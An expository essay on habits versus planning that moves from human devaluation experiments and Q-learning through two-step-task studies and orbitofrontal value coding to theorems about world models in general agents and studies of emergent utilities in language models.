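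Habits appear when people have to respond quickly. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people learned to press one of four keys for each of four symbols. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, and another for about 40 trials. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two symbols. When people had very little time to respond, the group with more practice pressed the old keys more often. When they had more than 600 milliseconds, the two groups did equally well.

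This swap changes which key is correct, not how much anyone wants the reward. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, compared swapping responses with spoiling a reward, after six days of identical training. With swapped responses, people made 28 percentage points fewer habitual errors when they had the most time than when they had the least. With a spoiled reward, extra time did not reduce how often people responded for it. On a measure that adjusts for people's general readiness to respond, time helped in both cases, but about seven times as much with swapped responses. Some participants had also forgotten which reward went with which picture, with accuracy falling from 93% in the first session to 79% in the last. An error of that kind looks like a habit even when the person is pursuing what they want.

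People evidently store some responses that no longer depend on what they want, but they can usually override them if they have about half a second to do so. This fits separate storage better than a mind that runs mostly on habit. However, the evidence is weaker than it may seem, because experimenters usually tell people when a reward has become worthless, which gives them good reason to think before responding.

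### Two quantities in one number

Computer scientists have a precise version of the contrast between planning and habit. A model-based agent has a model of the world that predicts what each action leads to, and it combines these predictions with the current values of the outcomes. A model-free agent stores a single number for each action in each situation, and picks the action with the highest number. Q-learning is a standard way to learn these numbers. After taking action *a* in situation *s*, receiving reward *r* and arriving in situation *s*′, the agent makes this change:

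new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [*r* + γ × (highest *Q* in *s*′) − old *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

The learning rate, α, controls how far each experience moves the number, and γ controls how much later rewards count. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, which is the difference between what the agent got (including its prospects in the new situation) and what it expected.

Suppose someone walks to a corner every morning. A left turn leads to a bakery, where they buy a pastry worth 10 to them, and a right turn leads to a café, where they have a coffee worth 6. After many mornings, with γ at 1, the number for turning left is 10 and the number for turning right is 6. Then, at a party, they fall ill after eating the same kind of pastry, and from then on a pastry is worth nothing to them. A model-based agent turns right the next morning, because it can work out that a left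 turn leads to a pastry it doesn't want. With a learning rate of 0.5, a Q-learner does this:

| Morning | Number for turning left | Number for buying the pastry | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | left |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | left |
| 3 | 7.5 | 2.5 | left |
| 4 | 5 | 1.25 | right |

On the first morning, the disappointment lowers only the number for buying the pastry. The number for the left turn takes two more mornings to fall below 6. This resembles the rats that changed the action nearest the sugar but kept performing the first one, although the rats changed the nearer action without a new disappointment.

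The number a Q-learner stores for an action combines belief with value. It would store 5 for a left turn if the turn always led to a pastry worth 5, or if it led half the time to a pastry worth 10 and otherwise to a locked door. The two umbrella walkers could have had different credences even though their choices always agree, but a Q-learner stores no separate credence. An observer who could read every number in its memory would still not find a probability for the pastry. Supporters of the obliqueness thesis suspect that some apparent values in the human brain are also numbers that combine belief with value.

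Some methods fall between these extremes. An agent can store how often each action has led to each later situation, given its usual habits, and multiply these frequencies by its current values. It would turn right as soon as it disliked pastries. But if roadworks diverted the left-hand street to the café, it would still associate a left turn with pastries until it had gone that way several times. Two experiments found a similar pattern in people, who adapted more easily to changes in rewards than to changes in the order of events. Such an agent keeps its values separate but mixes its beliefs about the world with its past decisions.

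### The two-step task

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) tested which method people use by having 17 people play 201 rounds of a two-step game. Players first picked one of two symbols, A or B. A led to a pink screen 70% of the time and to a blue one otherwise, while B usually led to blue. On each screen, players then picked one of two more symbols, each with a slowly changing chance of paying money.

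The informative rounds are those with an unusual result. Suppose someone picks A, lands on the blue screen by luck, and wins. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to pick A, because A was followed by a reward. A model-based learner concludes that the blue screen is good and becomes more likely to pick B. For example, if the blue screen now offers a 0.7 chance of winning and the pink one a 0.4 chance, the symbols are worth:

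A: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49

B: 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.61

People's choices showed both influences. Daw and colleagues fitted a model that takes a weighted average of the values calculated by each method. The median weight was 61% on the model-free value and 39% on the model-based one.

They also scanned the players' brains. Neuroscientists had associated the ventral striatum, an area deep in the brain, with the prediction errors of a purely model-free system. But activity there reflected both model-free and model-based values, and it reflected model-based values more strongly in players whose choices relied more on the model. Even if the brain calculates values in two ways, it does not seem to keep the results in separate places.

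Later work has cast doubt on whether players mix the two methods. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) gave players more detailed instructions and found that their choices were mainly model-based, with little or no model-free influence. Their account for a general audience, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, explains that people often misunderstand the game, and that a planner with mistaken beliefs can appear to use both methods. For instance, someone who thinks symbol A is lucky may return to it after any win.

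The opposite error is also possible. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) used simulations to show that model-free strategies can look model-based in some versions of the two-step task. A review of gambling research, *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?*, reports that people who fail devaluation tests tend to plan less in the two-step task, which may mean they have weak planning rather than strong habits.

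The 61% and 39% therefore do not reliably measure how much people plan. An observer who sees a player return to A after a lucky win has to decide whether the player's beliefs or method is unusual. The same difficulty arises in inferring credences and decision rules from choices.

### A common currency

Many neuroscientists think the brain compares options by giving each a value on a single scale, which they call a common currency. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded the activity of neurons in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while the monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. Some neurons responded to the value of the juice the monkey chose, whichever juice it was. If a monkey was indifferent between one drop of its favourite and three drops of the other, these neurons fired about equally for both.

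In *Efficiently irrational*, Glimcher argues that people, too, have a single value signal. An early brain-scanning study seemed to find one system that responded only to immediate rewards and another that was more patient. But people value delayed rewards less, so the scanner might have missed a weak response to them. Joseph Kable and Glimcher later found that activity in the supposedly impatient areas also tracked the value of delayed rewards, discounted at each person's own rate. This is evidence against the simplest form of the coalition theory, in which each part of a person has its own brain regions, though the parts could also share a region.

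In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)* (2021), Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv propose that animals may learn directly which action to take, without first giving each option a value on a common scale. Many things increase with the value of a reward, including attention and the effort an animal is about to make, so brain activity that rises with value need not represent value. In 2020 Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues changed monkeys' choices between juices by electrically stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex, which shows that the area helps to determine choices. It is less clear that it does so by storing a value, since stimulating neurons that favour a particular action could also change what a monkey picks.

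Whoever is right, a common currency would not be the utility in the factored model. Glimcher reports that neurons in another area, the parietal cortex, fired in proportion to expected utility, which already includes the probability of the reward. If a neuron fires equally for a certain reward worth 5 and an even chance of one worth 10, its firing rate, like a Q-learner's number, doesn't separate value from probability. To show that the parts are separate, researchers would need to find some activity that changes only with the probability and other activity that changes only with the prize. Devaluation experiments are better evidence for separate storage, because they change a value without changing the belief.

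### The cost of planning

Engineers can give an artificial agent a separate world model and list of goals. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that this is often a poor use of computing power. A system with separate parts has to search for a good plan each time it acts. A system that learned a policy directly, as a Q-learner does, did most of its computation during training and can act after one pass through its network. It also doesn't have to learn facts about the world that don't affect its reward.

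A planner that considers ten possible actions at each of five steps has to compare 100,000 sequences before every decision. Suppose one pass through a trained network takes as much computation as checking one sequence, and training the network takes as much as checking 100 million. The network, including its training, will then have used less computation than the planner after about 1,000 decisions. But if the goal changes every 500 decisions, and each change requires new training, planning uses less. The earlier argument that separate storage saves memory depended on change in the same way.

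Millidge concludes that full separation is one end of a range, and that different designs suit different needs. The argument is about efficiency, so it does not refute the claim that any goal could be combined with any level of intelligence. But it gives a reason to expect mixed designs in systems that do much the same job for a long time.

### World models inside capable agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that the behaviour of an agent that can pursue many different goals must contain enough information to reconstruct an accurate model of its environment, even if nobody built such a model into the agent.

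The theorem applies to an environment with these properties:

- it has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in;
- the agent has at least two actions to choose from, and can eventually get from any state to any other;
- the probability *P* that an action in one state leads to another given state does not change over time.

The agent receives a goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. An observer can then estimate each *P* from the agent's choices, with an error no larger than:

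√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot has to deal with a door that sometimes sticks. An observer can offer it a choice between two tasks: try the door 100 times and get it open more than 30 times, or try it 100 times and get it open 30 times or fewer. A competent robot picks the task that is more likely to succeed, which shows whether the door opens more or less than about 30% of the time. By changing the number 30 until the robot switches tasks, the observer can estimate the probability. If it is 0.3, the largest possible errors are:

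| Longest sequence of sub-goals, *n* | At least 90% as successful as the best agent | At least 50% as successful |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

An agent that can handle long sequences must have an accurate model even if it succeeds only half as often as it could. But Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any of the probabilities. They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. A simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

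*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and cannot see the whole state of their environment. It also shows that the result holds even if the agent is competent only at goals with two alternatives, like the robot's choice between two tasks.

The same choices fit many combinations of credences and utilities. An observer who sets the agent's goal can avoid this problem, because they already know what the agent is trying to achieve and can infer from its choices what it has learned about the world. This method assumes that the agent pursues the goals it receives, with a known rate of success.

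The theorem doesn't show whether the parts are stored separately. Richens and colleagues point out that it proves only that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. The information could be spread across the whole network and mixed with everything else the network has learned. The theorem also doesn't cover any values of the agent's own, because all the goals come from outside. If an agent follows instructions well but also slightly prefers blue doors, its world model may be recoverable while that preference is mixed with the rest of its policy.

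The theorem does support the claim that an agent that performs well on every goal in a large set can combine the same knowledge with any of those goals. People who can follow a wide range of unfamiliar instructions can probably do this too, even if their own desires are harder to replace.

### Utilities of language models

Large language models also take goals as inputs, but they seem to have some preferences of their own. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked whether one utility function could account for the answers. More capable models answered more consistently, and the utilities they gave to gambles were closer to the gambles' expected utility. The paper concludes that value systems emerge in these models without anyone designing them. It proposes methods for changing the utilities directly, since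 correcting a model's behaviour may not be enough.

Critics doubt that such answers reveal stable values. Another 2025 study, by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, found that models' answers to questions about cultural values varied greatly with the format of the question, and that models' views on some topics did not predict their views on others. A utility function can summarise a model's answers to one kind of question well and fail for another, just as a λ fitted to one set of gambles can fail elsewhere. The results of *Utility Engineering* are still hard to dismiss as noise, because random answers would not become more consistent as models improve.

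Consistency is also weak evidence of separate parts. The Q-learner at the corner ranks its two turns with perfect consistency, although its numbers mix belief with value. The result about gambles is more relevant, because a model has to treat probabilities and prizes differently to get the expected utility right. But when the prompt includes the probabilities, the model only has to combine two numbers it was given, so its success does not show how it stores its own credences. A good fit between a model's answers and a formula does not show what happens inside the network, and neither do Centaur's accurate predictions of human choices.

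A version of outcome devaluation would be more informative. A language model told that a traveller no longer likes pastries can plan a different route at once, but this tests only goals given in the prompt. To test the preferences a model acquired in training, researchers could train it further on documents that change one of its factual beliefs, such as how well a medicine works. A model with separate parts should then change its recommendation about the medicine but keep the same ranking of outcomes such as health, money and free time. Researchers could also train the model to give more weight to one of those outcomes and check whether its factual answers change. Developers train knowledge and preferences into the same set of weights, so changing one may also change the other.
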